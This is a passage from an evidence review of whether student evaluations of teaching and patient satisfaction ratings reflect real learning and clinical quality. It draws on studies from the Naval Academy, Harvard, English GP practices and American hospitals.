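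Most students in the Bocconi study went on to ordinary jobs, which addresses one complaint about evidence from the Air Force Academy. But the study covers one year group, and even the management programme, by far the largest, had only eight to ten classes in most courses, so a few unusual teachers may partly explain the negative correlation.

### Easy and difficult teachers at the US Naval Academy

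Testing the effort explanation requires a measure of how demanding each teacher is. Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021), in *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, used Rate My Professors, where students score teachers on difficulty as well as overall quality. They combined these scores with the US Naval Academy's records from 1997 to 2017, which covered 23,023 students taking compulsory pairs of courses in calculus, chemistry, physics, English and social science. First-year students couldn't choose their first-semester teachers. They could rank timetables for the second semester, but the system didn't show teachers' names, and the assignment of students to sections still looked random when checked against their test scores and school results.

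Students whose first teacher had an overall rating about one point higher did slightly worse in the next course, by 0.020 grade points on a scale from 0 to 4, or about 0.02 standard deviations. But highly rated teachers also tended to be easier, with a correlation of −0.6 between the overall and difficulty scores. When Insler and colleagues compared teachers of equal difficulty, a higher overall rating predicted grades 0.019 points higher. A higher difficulty score predicted a gain of 0.078 points, about four times as much.

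The ratings contained some information about good teaching, but students' preference for easy courses more than cancelled it out. Teachers who were in both the easiest quarter and the best-liked quarter were associated with later grades 0.12 points lower than those of more typical teachers. Low ratings were not a sign of good teaching either. Easy teachers in the lowest-rated quarter were associated with later grades at least as low (−0.16), and only the difficult teachers in that quarter were associated with higher grades than typical teachers (+0.05).

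Insler and colleagues also separated a teacher's effect on exam marks from the teacher's generosity with course grades. In calculus, chemistry and physics at the Naval Academy, a committee marked the final exam, while the teacher influenced the rest of the grade. Teachers whose students did one standard deviation better on the exam raised those students' grades in the next course by 0.029 points. Teachers who were one standard deviation more generous than their students' exam results justified lowered grades in the next course by 0.058 points. Unlike in the Air Force result, teachers who improved exam results also improved later ones, so drilling for the exam can't have been the main way they raised exam marks.

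However, Insler and colleagues compared students who had received the same grade in the first course, which weakens their estimates for both generosity and ratings. A student with a B from a generous teacher probably knows less than one with a B from a strict teacher, and would do worse in the next course even if generosity did no harm. Adding controls for earlier grades and each student's general level changed the estimate for generosity from −0.019 to −0.058. The reported effect of popular, easy teachers is probably too large for the same reason.

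The evidence on ratings is also weaker than the 51,122 course results in the comparisons suggest, because only 321 teachers had profiles on the site. Each had about 13 reviews, from students who chose to write them. The researchers accounted for similarities among one student's results, but not for all of a teacher's students sharing a single rating, so the true margins of error are likely to be wider than the published ones.

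### Does demanding teaching explain the results?

The Naval Academy's difficulty scores are the most direct evidence that students learn more from demanding teachers and like them less. Some of the Air Force results are consistent with this. Professors with more than three years' experience had effects 0.79 standard deviations lower in calculus and 0.66 higher in later courses. Carrell and West suggest that newer teachers stuck closely to the tested material, which all staff could see before the exam, while experienced teachers taught the subject more broadly.

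They also suggest that students who got a poor grade in calculus might work harder in the next course to make up for it, while students who had succeeded easily might relax. In that case, the first teachers changed how hard students worked rather than how much calculus they knew. In the Naval Academy's three-semester calculus sequence, a generous teacher in the first course lowered grades in the third by 0.08 points, compared with 0.15 for a generous teacher in the second. Part of the effect therefore outlasts the next course, but either bad study habits or gaps in knowledge could last that long. For a university deciding whom to promote, the distinction may not matter much, since either way the teacher has left students less prepared.

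Later grades are a noisy measure of earlier teaching. Many things besides an old calculus teacher affect an engineering grade, and at the Air Force Academy the variation between individual calculus sections was about nine times the variation between professors. This noise pulls correlations towards zero, so it could hide a modest positive relationship between ratings and lasting learning. It is a less likely explanation for the negative relationship found at all three universities, because random errors would make some results positive and some negative. However, three universities is a small sample, and academics may find a surprising negative result easier to publish than a null result.

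The settings are unusual too. Air Force students pay no tuition, must normally graduate within four years and then serve for five. The Academy admitted 14% of applicants in 2007, and many of its teachers were young officers with master's degrees. Insler and colleagues argue that the Naval Academy is closer to an ordinary college because at least half its teachers are civilian academics. Bocconi is not military. But all three schools are selective, and at each one, teachers of the same course shared a syllabus and an exam. Most university teachers have more freedom. They could use it to teach better, or to cut difficult material and give everyone a good grade, so the relationship between ratings and learning could be stronger or weaker elsewhere.

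Popular teachers may also be good at persuading students to continue with a subject, which grades in compulsory courses don't measure. Carrell and West cite a study by Hoffmann and Oreopoulos that found students' ratings of a professor were related to whether they dropped the course and whether they took more courses in the subject. A student who takes three more statistics courses because of an inspiring teacher may end up knowing far more than one who did slightly better in the next compulsory course.

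Even the positive relationship between ratings and current results does not appear everywhere. Boring, Ottoboni and Stark (2016), in *Student evaluations of teaching (mostly) do not measure teaching effectiveness*, used a natural experiment at a French university, where first-year students had little control over which teacher they got. They analyzed 23,001 evaluations of 379 teachers in six compulsory courses. Ratings were only weakly related to final exam results, with a relationship close to zero on average. This is closer to the corrected average from the multisection studies than to the Air Force figures.

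### Why surveys of school pupils look better

The Measures of Effective Teaching project, which the Gates Foundation funded in American schools, produced more encouraging results. More than 80,000 pupils completed its surveys (Egalite and Kisida, 2016), which asked, among other things, whether their teacher cared about them, explained clearly and made the work interesting. The project's 2010 report, *Learning about Teaching*, found that teachers whom pupils rated favourably in one class tended to produce larger test gains in their other classes. The relationship was modest, but one unusually good group of pupils could not account for it, because the ratings and the gains came from different classes.

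The project's results differ from those at the universities largely because it measured a different outcome. It compared surveys with test-score gains over a single school year. The equivalent at the Air Force Academy is performance in the current course, which was also positively related to ratings. Gains within a single year can fade quickly. Carrell and West cite an estimate by Jacob, Lefgren and Sims that only about 20% of a school teacher's effect on test scores lasts into the following year.

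Insler and colleagues, however, cite research by Chetty and colleagues in which primary school teachers who raised test scores also improved their pupils' prospects as adults, including in the labour market. Test gains in primary school may therefore be a better sign of lasting benefit than exam results in a calculus course. This makes the pupils' surveys more promising, but it doesn't establish that they predict lasting benefit, because a survey modestly related to test gains could be related only to the part of those gains that fades.

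Pupils also know their teachers better. A ten-year-old may spend most of every school day with one teacher for a year, while a university student might see a professor for a few hours a week for one semester. The extra contact gives pupils more chances to notice whether a teacher's explanations work, and a single entertaining lesson or bad mark should affect their ratings less.

The wording of the questions may also matter. In the 2010 report, pupils' answers about whether the teacher kept order and demanded hard work were among those most closely related to test gains. These questions ask pupils to describe the class, and pupils who dislike hard work can still say that their teacher demands it. Insler and colleagues point out that university forms seldom ask how difficult a teacher is compared with others. But at the Naval Academy, students' answers to that question predicted later grades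 better than their overall ratings did.

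## Do patients give higher ratings to clinically better care?

Hospitals and general practices with higher patient ratings tend to provide slightly better clinical care. In the largest studies of whether staff gave the recommended treatments, the correlation with patient ratings was roughly 0.1 to 0.2, close to the 0.12 that Uttl and colleagues calculated for teaching after correcting for small-study effects. Several American studies of surgery have also found fewer deaths at highly rated hospitals. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from researchers reporting whether a relationship was statistically significant rather than how large it was.

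### The favourable evidence

Supporters of patient surveys often cite Doyle, Lennox and Bell's 2013 systematic review of 55 studies. The reviewers counted 429 positive associations between patients' experience and the safety or effectiveness of care, and 127 cases with no association. Of the 40 studies they examined individually, only one had any negative associations. The outcomes ranged from deaths and infections to whether patients took their medicine and went for screening. The reviewers concluded that experience belongs beside safety and effectiveness as a pillar of quality.

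Contented patients may rate everything generously, including their own health, which would create a correlation even if their treatment was no better than anyone else's. When patients assessed their own health, the review found a positive association in 61 cases and none in 36. When clinicians or medical records supplied the outcome, it found a positive association in 29 cases and none in 11, so patients' generosity about their own health can't explain all the positive findings.

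The evidence was most one-sided for adherence, or whether patients follow their prescribed treatment. The review included a meta-analysis in which 125 of 127 studies linked better communication by clinicians to better adherence. Patients also had 1.62 times the odds of adhering if their doctors had been trained in communication. Good communication may therefore improve health by making patients more likely to follow their treatment, even if doctors who explain things well are no better at diagnosis.

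Jha, Orav and colleagues (2008), in *Patients' Perception of Hospital Care in the United States*, tested more directly whether patients give higher ratings to hospitals with better clinical care. They compared the first national HCAHPS results, from 2,429 hospitals, with 24 measures of whether staff had followed evidence-based practice for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia and the prevention of surgical complications. A hospital's clinical score was the percentage of recommended actions that staff took. Hospitals in the top quarter for patient ratings had clinical scores about 2 to 4 percentage points higher than those in the bottom quarter. The gap was similar after the researchers adjusted for size, location, teaching status, nurse staffing and other hospital characteristics.

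Death rates are harder to dismiss as a measure of care than completed checklists. Mehta, Tsilimigras and colleagues (2020), in *Is Patient Satisfaction Dictated by Quality of Care*, studied 60,446 Medicare patients who had major cancer surgery in 2016 and 2017. After adjustment, patients at hospitals with poor or average satisfaction had 22% higher odds of dying within 90 days than patients at the best-rated hospitals (95% confidence interval 9% to 36%). If 5 of every 100 patients died at the best-rated hospitals, 22% higher odds would mean about 6 of every 100 at the others.

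Patients who died in hospital never received the survey, so their own answers can't have lowered the ratings. Something about the hospitals must have linked survival to the ratings other patients gave, unless the adjustment missed differences in how sick the patients were. Mehta and colleagues suggest that good care leads directly to satisfaction, but an observational study can't establish that.

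### What a count of positive findings leaves out

Doyle and colleagues counted an association as positive if a measure of patients' experience had a statistically significant relationship with at least one clinical outcome. They merged closely related aspects of experience, such as listening and empathy, to avoid counting the same finding twice. They did not compare the strength of the associations, and they acknowledged that journals may favour positive results.

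As in the research on teaching, statistical significance depends heavily on the size of the study. Across 7,759 general practices, any correlation above about 0.02 is significant, though one that small is useless for telling good practices from bad ones. Across 31 hospitals, the threshold is about 0.36. In a count like Doyle's, a correlation of 0.03 across the practices would therefore be a positive finding, while one of 0.30 across the hospitals would count as no association. The total of 429 is good evidence that the relationship is usually positive, but it would be much the same whether the typical correlation was 0.05 or 0.5.

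In *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, King, Ainley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 studies published between 2000 and 2023. Seven found positive associations on every measure, six found none, and 17 had mixed results. Of the mixed studies, seven found mostly significant associations, five found mostly non-significant ones, and five had results that depended on the analysis. King and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and none of the studies was a randomised trial.

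None of the studies linked better experience to worse safety. If the two were unrelated, some of the studies should have found a significant negative association by chance, since most tested several measures. Selective publication could have removed such results, but a small positive relationship is a simpler explanation. The reviewers also argue that improvements in experience and safety can reinforce each other, but the evidence for this is thin, since they describe causality as unknown. They work for a charity that sells patient experience surveys, and Uttl, Cnudde and White found similar interests behind much of the early research on teaching.

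No meta-analysis appears to have pooled the correlations between patients' ratings and clinical quality, as meta-analyses have for teaching. King and colleagues expected the studies to differ too much in design and outcomes to average. Addo, Mykletun and Olsen (2026), in *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective*, searched seven databases for quantitative studies of patient experience, patient outcomes and the working climate in hospitals, and also synthesised the results qualitatively. The claim that the relationship is weak therefore rests on reviews and a few large single studies. Nobody has been able to apply the corrections for small-study effects that reduced the estimates for teaching.

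### How strong is the relationship?

The largest of those single studies, *Relationship Between Clinical Quality and Patient Experience* (Llanwarne, Abel and colleagues, 2013), covered 7,759 general practices in England. It compared patients' answers to the national GP Patient Survey with clinical scores from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a national scheme that pays practices according to their performance. All the correlations between the survey and the summary clinical scores were positive, and most were statistically significant, but the highest was 0.18 and more than half were 0.11 or lower.

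With a correlation of 0.18, patient ratings and clinical quality share about 3% of their variance. A practice in the upper half of the patient ratings would have roughly a 56% chance of being in the upper half for clinical quality, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.11, the chance would be about 54%. Llanwarne and colleagues concluded that clinical quality and patient experience are mostly distinct and should be assessed separately.

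The results of Jha and colleagues imply correlations of about the same size, although they are usually cited as evidence that patients give higher ratings to clinically better care. If patient ratings and clinical scores both follow bell curves, the average clinical scores of hospitals in the top and bottom quarters for ratings should differ by about 2.5 standard deviations times the correlation. The last column of the table uses this rule to convert the published gaps into approximate correlations.

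| Adjusted clinical score (%) | Lowest-rated quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest-rated quarter | Standard deviation between hospitals | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| Heart failure | 82.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 10.9 | 0.12 |
| Pneumonia | 88.5 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 0.16 |
| Surgery | 82.8 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 8.1 | 0.14 |

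The conversion is rough, partly because clinical scores near 100% can't follow a bell curve. Still, one study tested American hospitals and the other English general practices, with different surveys and clinical measures, and their results fall in almost the same range. The researchers mainly disagree about how to interpret them. Jha and colleagues emphasise that hospitals can provide both good clinical care and a good experience, and a small positive correlation is enough to support that. For a patient choosing a practice or an insurer setting payments, the size of the correlation matters more.

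In the table, 2.5 of the 3.3 points separating the top and bottom quarters for heart failure lie between the lowest-rated quarter and the one above it. Pneumonia has a similar pattern, which a single correlation would hide. A poor rating may therefore be a better reason to look into a hospital's clinical care than an excellent rating is to trust it.

Noise in the measurements may make the relationship look weaker than it is. If patients' ratings had a reliability of 0.8 and the clinical scores only 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.18 would correspond to a true one of about 0.28. Even then, a practice in the upper half of the ratings would have only about a 59% chance of being clinically above average.

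A smaller study is most often cited against the ratings. In 2013 a team led from Johns Hopkins University, including Heather Lyu and Martin Makary, compared patient satisfaction at 31 American hospitals with how often staff followed four surgical safety practices. Satisfaction had no significant correlation with giving antibiotics to prevent infection (−0.22), removing hair safely (−0.01), taking out urinary catheters on time (−0.09) or taking steps to prevent blood clots (0.10). The team found little evidence that satisfaction predicts the quality of surgical care, as KFF Health News' *Patient Satisfaction May Not Be A Good Indicator Of Surgical Quality* reported.

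With 31 hospitals, the study was too small to distinguish a weak relationship from none. If the true correlation were 0.1, it would find a significant result only about one time in twelve. For three of the four measures, the 95% confidence interval includes 0.18, the highest correlation in the English data. The hospitals were also unusual. 2 Minute Medicine's *Patient satisfaction a poor surgical quality indicator* points out that they were all urban and mostly academic, and had volunteered for a survey of staff attitudes. It also notes that the patient survey was not specific to surgery. The study rules out a strong relationship between patient ratings and these four precautions, but it doesn't conflict with Jha and colleagues' findings.

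One of the larger correlations in that staff survey was 0.30, between patient satisfaction and employees' view of the hospital's overall safety culture, but this too was not significant. It is still higher than any correlation that Llanwarne and colleagues found, and a count of associations would record nearly all of theirs as positive.

### Process, deaths, complications and readmissions

The results depend on how researchers define good care. Process measures record whether staff followed recommended procedures, which most patients can't check. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, doesn't know when the antibiotic was given. Hospitals also score so well on some of these measures that they hardly differ. ECRI (2015), a patient safety organisation, summarised a study in *Annals of Surgery* of 2,953 American hospitals that performed at least one of six common operations. Staff followed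 the recommended procedures 96.5% of the time in the quarter of hospitals with the highest patient satisfaction, and 95.5% in the quarter with the lowest.

The same study found a larger difference in deaths: 3.1% of patients died at the highest-rated quarter of hospitals and 3.6% at the lowest-rated quarter, or one fewer death for every 200 operations. A patient could reasonably care about this difference, even though it corresponds to a weak relationship. But it is hard to apply to a single hospital, because one that performs 200 operations a year with a true death rate of 3% will have anywhere from about 2 to 11 deaths in most years by chance alone. Researchers can detect the difference only because they compare hundreds of hospitals with hundreds of others.

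Greg Sacks and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 103,866 patients over 65 who had surgery at 180 hospitals. After adjusting for risks before surgery, patients at the quarter of hospitals with the highest satisfaction had 15% lower odds of dying within 30 days than patients at the lowest quarter (95% confidence interval 1% to 27%). The highest-rated hospitals also had fewer minor complications, but according to Cardiovascular Business' *Patient satisfaction is associated with lower 30-day mortality rates*, satisfaction was not related to major complications or readmissions.

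Fewer patients died at the highest-rated hospitals, although just as many had major complications, because patients there were less likely to die once a complication had occurred (Sacks and colleagues). Researchers call a death after a complication "failure to rescue." Staff can prevent some of these deaths by noticing early that a patient is deteriorating. Patients may notice the same attentiveness when they press the call button, so their ratings may partly reflect something that saves lives.

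Another study, by Kennedy and described in The Hospitalist, had similarly mixed results. High satisfaction was associated with a low mortality index, but not with the other patient safety indicators or with compliance with recommended surgical procedures.

Not every study of deaths found a clear link with patient ratings. According to Fox News' *Patient ratings not linked to cancer surgery outcomes*, Jason Wright of Columbia University and colleagues examined more than 63,000 patients who had tumours removed at 448 hospitals. The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists, described the relationship they found between satisfaction and surgical outcomes as weak. Wright's data came from records of hospital stays in 2009 and 2010, which don't cover deaths after discharge, whereas Mehta and colleagues followed patients for 90 days. This might explain part of the difference in results. A later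 analysis of 373,692 cancer operations at 2,617 hospitals supported Mehta's findings. It found fewer deaths, complications and readmissions at hospitals where more patients reported excellent satisfaction.

The evidence on readmissions is also mixed. In the *Annals of Surgery* study, the highest-rated quarter of hospitals readmitted 12.3% of patients and the lowest-rated quarter readmitted 13.6%, but Sacks and colleagues found no relationship. One would expect some link, since patients who leave without understanding what to do about a fever or a new drug are more likely to come back. But patients also come back because they are frail or have nobody at home to help, and hospitals have limited control over either.

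The evidence is most consistent for deaths after surgery, but even that evidence comes from observational studies of American hospitals. Results for complications and other safety measures vary by indicator.

### Patients, doctors and hospitals

It also matters whether researchers compare hospitals or individual patients. Most of the favourable American studies compared hospitals, averaging hundreds of survey responses for each. Studies of individual patients don't have this averaging. Jha and colleagues cite one by Chang and colleagues, which found no relationship between elderly patients' overall ratings and the technical quality of their care in two managed-care organisations.

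A relationship among individual patients is also harder to interpret. King and colleagues describe a study by Kemp and colleagues in which patients who suffered at least one adverse event in hospital gave lower ratings to their doctors, their nurses and their care overall. Those patients were reacting to harm that had annoyed and frightened them, but bad luck causes some complications even in excellent hospitals. Higher ratings can also accompany worse outcomes. In an American study by Fenton and colleagues, the most satisfied patients had higher mortality.

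Studies of individual doctors fall between the two, since a doctor has fewer patients than a hospital and may have only a handful with any one disease. Doyle and colleagues' review included a study of American primary care that used HEDIS, the Healthcare Effectiveness Data and Information Set, which records things like cancer screening and diabetes management. Some aspects of patients' experience were better where clinical scores were better, but patients' ratings of continuity and of their dealings with the clinical team were sometimes higher where clinical scores were lower. No other study in the review found negative associations.

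The study compared many pairs of measures, so such a result could be chance, but it could also be real. A doctor working alone may know every patient well but have no system for reminding them about screening, while a large clinic may send every reminder on time but have patients see a different doctor at each visit. Combining the two kinds of experience into one score would hide this difference.

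Even for whole insurance plans, the results depend on what members are asked. In a study of Medicare managed-care plans by Schneider and colleagues, cited by Jha and colleagues, members of plans with better HEDIS scores reported better experiences with customer service and with getting information, but they did not rate their plans higher overall.

Case mix can distort comparisons at any of these levels, and in either direction. *Patient experiences with family medicine*, a study conducted after the Dutch health care reforms of 2006, found that older patients and those without a chronic illness reported more positive experiences. Old age and chronic illness both raise the risk of death. Ignoring age would therefore make highly rated hospitals look more dangerous than they are, while ignoring chronic illness would make them look safer, and the two errors may not cancel out.

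The adjustments to HCAHPS scores correct only the ratings, so researchers have to adjust the clinical results separately. Process measures need little adjustment, because they count only patients who should have received the treatment. Death rates need the most adjustment, but most of the surgical studies use billing and discharge records, which contain little information about how frail a patient was. If wealthier and fitter patients tend to choose hospitals with good reputations, part of the difference in death rates comes from differences between patients, not care. The same problem arises when able students choose popular teachers. The Air Force Academy solved it by assigning students at random, but no study of hospitals has done this with patients.

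Missing data from hospitals and patients could also shift the correlation, though it is hard to say which way. About 40% of hospitals in the data that Jha and colleagues used had not reported patient ratings, and those hospitals had lower clinical scores. On average, only 36% of invited patients answered the survey.

### Nurse staffing as a common cause

Ratings and clinical outcomes may be related because both depend on a third factor, and nurse staffing is the best candidate. When a ward has enough nurses, they can answer call buttons quickly and explain medicines, which patients can see and rate. They can also notice when a patient's breathing changes, which may help the patient live longer.

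Several studies link nurse staffing to ratings. Jha and colleagues found that 65.9% of patients rated their hospital 9 or 10 in the quarter of hospitals with the most nurses per patient, compared with 60.5% in the quarter with the fewest, after adjusting for other characteristics. The difference was greater for nursing services than for communication with doctors, as one would expect if the nurses were responsible for it. In Mehta and colleagues' study of cancer surgery, a higher nurse-to-bed ratio was associated with 4.57 times the odds of top satisfaction. Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2018), in *Patient satisfaction with hospital care and nurses in England*, examined how 66,348 National Health Service patients' views of their care related to nurse staffing and nurses' working conditions.

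The link from staffing to survival is less certain. Jha and colleagues cite several studies in which better-staffed units had fewer complications and deaths, and others that found no relationship. Staffing also can't fully explain the process results, because the gap in clinical care between highly and poorly rated hospitals remained after they adjusted for it. Good management might explain some of the remaining gap, since a hospital that organises its wards well will probably be better at both talking to patients and following guidelines.

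Surgical volume is another possible common cause. In the study that The Hospitalist described, 62% of hospitals with high surgical volume had high patient satisfaction, compared with 38% of the others. Surgical teams that often perform a difficult operation also tend to lose fewer patients. A high-volume hospital could therefore have satisfied patients and low mortality without either causing the other.

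Whether this matters depends on how people use the ratings. A rating that reflects good staffing is still a useful hint about safety for a patient with no other information, but it is much less useful to someone who can look up the staffing level and the number of operations. The distinction is crucial for a hospital trying to improve, because hiring nurses might raise both ratings and survival, but raising ratings in another way, such as serving better food, would not change survival.

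### Which parts of care do patients report accurately?

In the English data, the questions most closely related to clinical quality were about access. The correlation with clinical scores was 0.18 for booking ahead, 0.17 for seeing a preferred doctor, 0.16 for getting through by telephone and 0.15 for getting an urgent appointment. Llanwarne and colleagues found very low correlations for questions about how doctors and nurses treated patients personally. Patients know whether a practice answers the phone, and a practice that manages its phones and appointments well is probably also better at calling in patients with diabetes for check-ups, whereas a doctor's warmth has little to do with either.

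Hospital patients' answers to specific questions differ in a similar way. King and colleagues report a study in which hospitals' rates of safety problems were related to whether patients always received help when they wanted it and whether staff controlled their pain, but not to whether staff explained medicines or gave information at discharge. Prompt help is easy to observe and may directly prevent harm, such as a fall by a patient who can't wait any longer and tries to reach the toilet alone.

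King and colleagues suggest that detailed questions might be better than overall ratings, but the studies they collected don't settle the matter. All six studies that found no association used only overall measures of experience, but so did five of the seven that found consistent associations. Studies with more questions also have more chances to find at least one significant result, so fewer of them will find no association even if their questions are no better. A fairer test would compare how well each type of question predicts the same outcome in the same hospitals.

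Patients can also report some medical harm. Doyle and colleagues describe two studies in which patients' accounts of adverse events in hospital agreed with their medical records. In another study, medical reviewers judged only 2% of the errors patients reported to be real clinical errors, and reclassified most of the others as misunderstandings or problems of behaviour or communication. The reviewers may have been too forgiving of their colleagues. Still, patients probably can't be relied on to judge whether an unpleasant event was a medical mistake, though they are better placed to report that it happened and that nobody explained it.

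### Online reviews of doctors

*Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance on measures of quality, value, and peer review* (Daskivich, Houman and colleagues, 2018) compared the scores of 78 specialists on five review websites with measures such as readmissions, length of stay and avoidance of unnecessary tests. It found no significant relationship between the scores and these measures, or between the scores and the opinions of other doctors and administrators. Depending on the website, between 5% and 32% of the specialists in the bottom quarter for clinical performance were also in the bottom quarter for online ratings, compared with about 25% expected by chance. With only 78 doctors, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but patients who used the sites to avoid the worst specialists would have had little success.

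Online reviews seem to track clinical quality somewhat better for whole hospitals than for individual doctors. Greaves, Pape and colleagues (2012), in *Associations Between Web-Based Patient Ratings and Objective Measures of Hospital Quality*, found that English hospitals with better reviews on a National Health Service website tended to have lower death and readmission rates. A hospital gets more reviews than a doctor, so a few angry or delighted patients affect its average less, and its death rate is also less noisy than one doctor's. But the hospital comparison raises the same doubts about case mix and staffing as the formal surveys, and a hospital's good average is little help in choosing among its surgeons.

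## What do the ratings respond to besides quality?

Ratings correlate so weakly with learning and with clinical quality that most of the variation in ratings must come from something else. Some of it is chance, such as which students filled in the form. To find the other influences, researchers have changed one thing about a lecture or a teacher and kept the rest the same. Apart from generous grades and granted requests, which professionals can give on purpose, the main candidates are how easy learning feels, how well a lecturer performs, the teacher's gender, and how pleasant the surroundings are.

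An influence of this kind is an error only if it changes the rating without changing what people use the rating to judge. If patients rate a hospital higher because their rooms were quiet, the rating could mislead an insurer who wants to reward safe surgery, since a quiet room is no evidence of a surgeon's skill. The same rating could still help a patient decide where to recover, because quiet is part of a good hospital stay.

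### The feeling of learning

Many SET forms ask students how much they have learned. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested whether students can tell. They studied 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of each course, they randomly divided the students between two classrooms, each with an instructor the students had not met. One group studied static equilibrium through active learning while the other had a lecture on the same topic. In the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods, so every student experienced both methods and each instructor taught both.

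Both groups had the same handouts, slides and worked solutions. In the lectures, the instructor solved the problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active classes, students tried each problem in small groups before seeing the solution, while the instructor walked around to help. At the end of each class, both groups answered four questions about it, mainly whether they felt they had "learned a great deal", and took a 12-question test. The instructors never saw the tests, and the researcher who wrote the tests never saw the teaching materials.

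After the active classes, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but 0.56 lower on feeling of learning. If both measures follow bell curves, switching from a lecture to an active class would move an average student up to about the 68th percentile on the test and down to about the 29th on feeling of learning. Students also thought the lectures were better taught and were keener to have all their physics classes taught that way.

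Deslauriers and colleagues attribute much of this to fluency, or how easily people take in information. A skilled lecturer makes a hard problem look easy, and a student who can follow the solution may assume she could have produced it. Students who struggle with the problem themselves find out what they don't know. Of the 17 students the researchers interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, and 16 found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. None complained about working in groups, which would have been a more obvious reason to dislike the active classes.

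Beginners also lack the knowledge to judge their own progress, as in Kruger and Dunning's experiments with Cornell students. At Harvard, students who already knew more mechanics had a sense of their progress that matched their test results more closely.

The evidence for the role of fluency is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Students who agreed that the instructor was "effective at teaching" rated their feeling of learning 0.51 standard deviations higher. Once the researchers controlled for this answer, the teaching method made no significant difference to the feeling of learning. They treated the answer as a measure of fluency because students in interviews said they took "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth. But students answered both questions about the class within minutes, and someone who had enjoyed it might have answered both generously.

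Two classes also give students much less evidence than a semester does. By the time students fill in a SET form, they have usually done homework and had some marks back, and Deslauriers and colleagues accept that students may discover the value of active learning on their own. Near the start of another physics course, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk about the experiment and how misleading fluency can be. At the end, over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved during the semester. There was no comparison course without the talk, so some might have changed their minds anyway.

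But the gap can last for a whole course. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot. The comparison was observational, so differences between the courses or their teachers may explain part of the gap.

A similar pattern appeared in mathematics. Inglis (2019) describes research on e-Proofs, which explained proofs to students on screen. Students who used them learned less but felt they had learned more. His explanation is that students benefit from having to construct their own explanations, which the e-Proofs made unnecessary.

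Medical students reacted differently. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a randomised trial in which students tried both methods and felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that students with a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning, or that the content made the difference. Students with stronger and weaker academic records responded alike, which gives the first explanation little support.

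Ratings can also stay the same when teaching improves. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups to analyse either data from an experiment they had just taken part in or a ready-made dataset. Using data from their own experiment was associated with more knowledge and confidence, but not with better evaluations. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in evaluations.

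These results make the effort explanation for the Bocconi and Naval Academy findings more believable. Teachers at those schools differed in many ways besides how hard they made students work. At Harvard, the content was identical and each instructor taught both ways, yet students still preferred the version in which they learned less.

### Delivery

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, gave him the name Dr Myron L. Fox and an impressive fictitious biography, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. Armstrong (1980) recounts that on three occasions he spoke for an hour and took questions for another 30 minutes, to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. The talk mixed contradictions, invented logic and irrelevant jokes, but the audiences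 found it clear and stimulating, and nobody realised that it was nonsense. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) reports that favourable responses outnumbered unfavourable ones in all three sessions.

The lecture can't show that ratings are invalid, though opponents of SETs have often cited it as proof. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had no comparison group. By also having a dull speaker read the same nonsense, or the actor give a sound lecture, they could have separated the effect of his charm from that of his supposed credentials or the audience's politeness. They also didn't test what anyone had learned, so the ratings can't be compared with learning. And the listeners heard only a single talk on an unfamiliar subject, while students in a semester-long course have more chances to notice that their lecturer makes no sense, especially if they have to pass an exam.

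Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several new groups of students. They checked whether the high ratings came from people who agree with any statement put to them, from the speaker's supposed prestige, or from students' ignorance of the subject. The students consistently liked the lecture, but when asked directly, they did not believe they had learned anything. This counts against the claim by Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly that a good performer could seduce an audience into feeling that it had learned.

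This seems to conflict with the Harvard experiment, where students overestimated how much they had learned from lectures. But the Harvard lectures contained real physics, and it is probably easier to notice that you have learned nothing than that you have learned somewhat less than you could have. The wording of the form matters too, since Dr Fox would do well if it asked whether the lecturer was stimulating, and probably badly if it asked what students had learned.

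Later experiments added real content and a test. Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* describes one in which 207 students saw lectures that differed in how much they covered and in how "seductive" the delivery was, then rated the lecture and took a 26-item test. Students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content when the delivery was dull, but the amount of content made no difference to the ratings when the delivery was seductive. Knight reports that Williams and Ware found the same in 1976, with three levels of content and two of expressiveness.

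So a lively lecturer can get good ratings while covering less. But the 207 students also scored higher on the test after seductive lectures, so the delivery both raised ratings and helped them learn. In online teaching experiments with a total of 1,465 participants, Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer (*Teacher’s nonverbal expressiveness boosts students’ attitudes and achievements*) also found that more expressive teachers received better evaluations and their students learned more.

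Shana Carpenter and colleagues got a different result in 2013, when they showed students a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or avoided eye contact, spoke unclearly and lacked flow. According to Deslauriers and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, students expected to remember less from the halting lecturer but remembered just as much. The effect of delivery on students' estimates was close to pure error here, because delivery did not change how much they learned.

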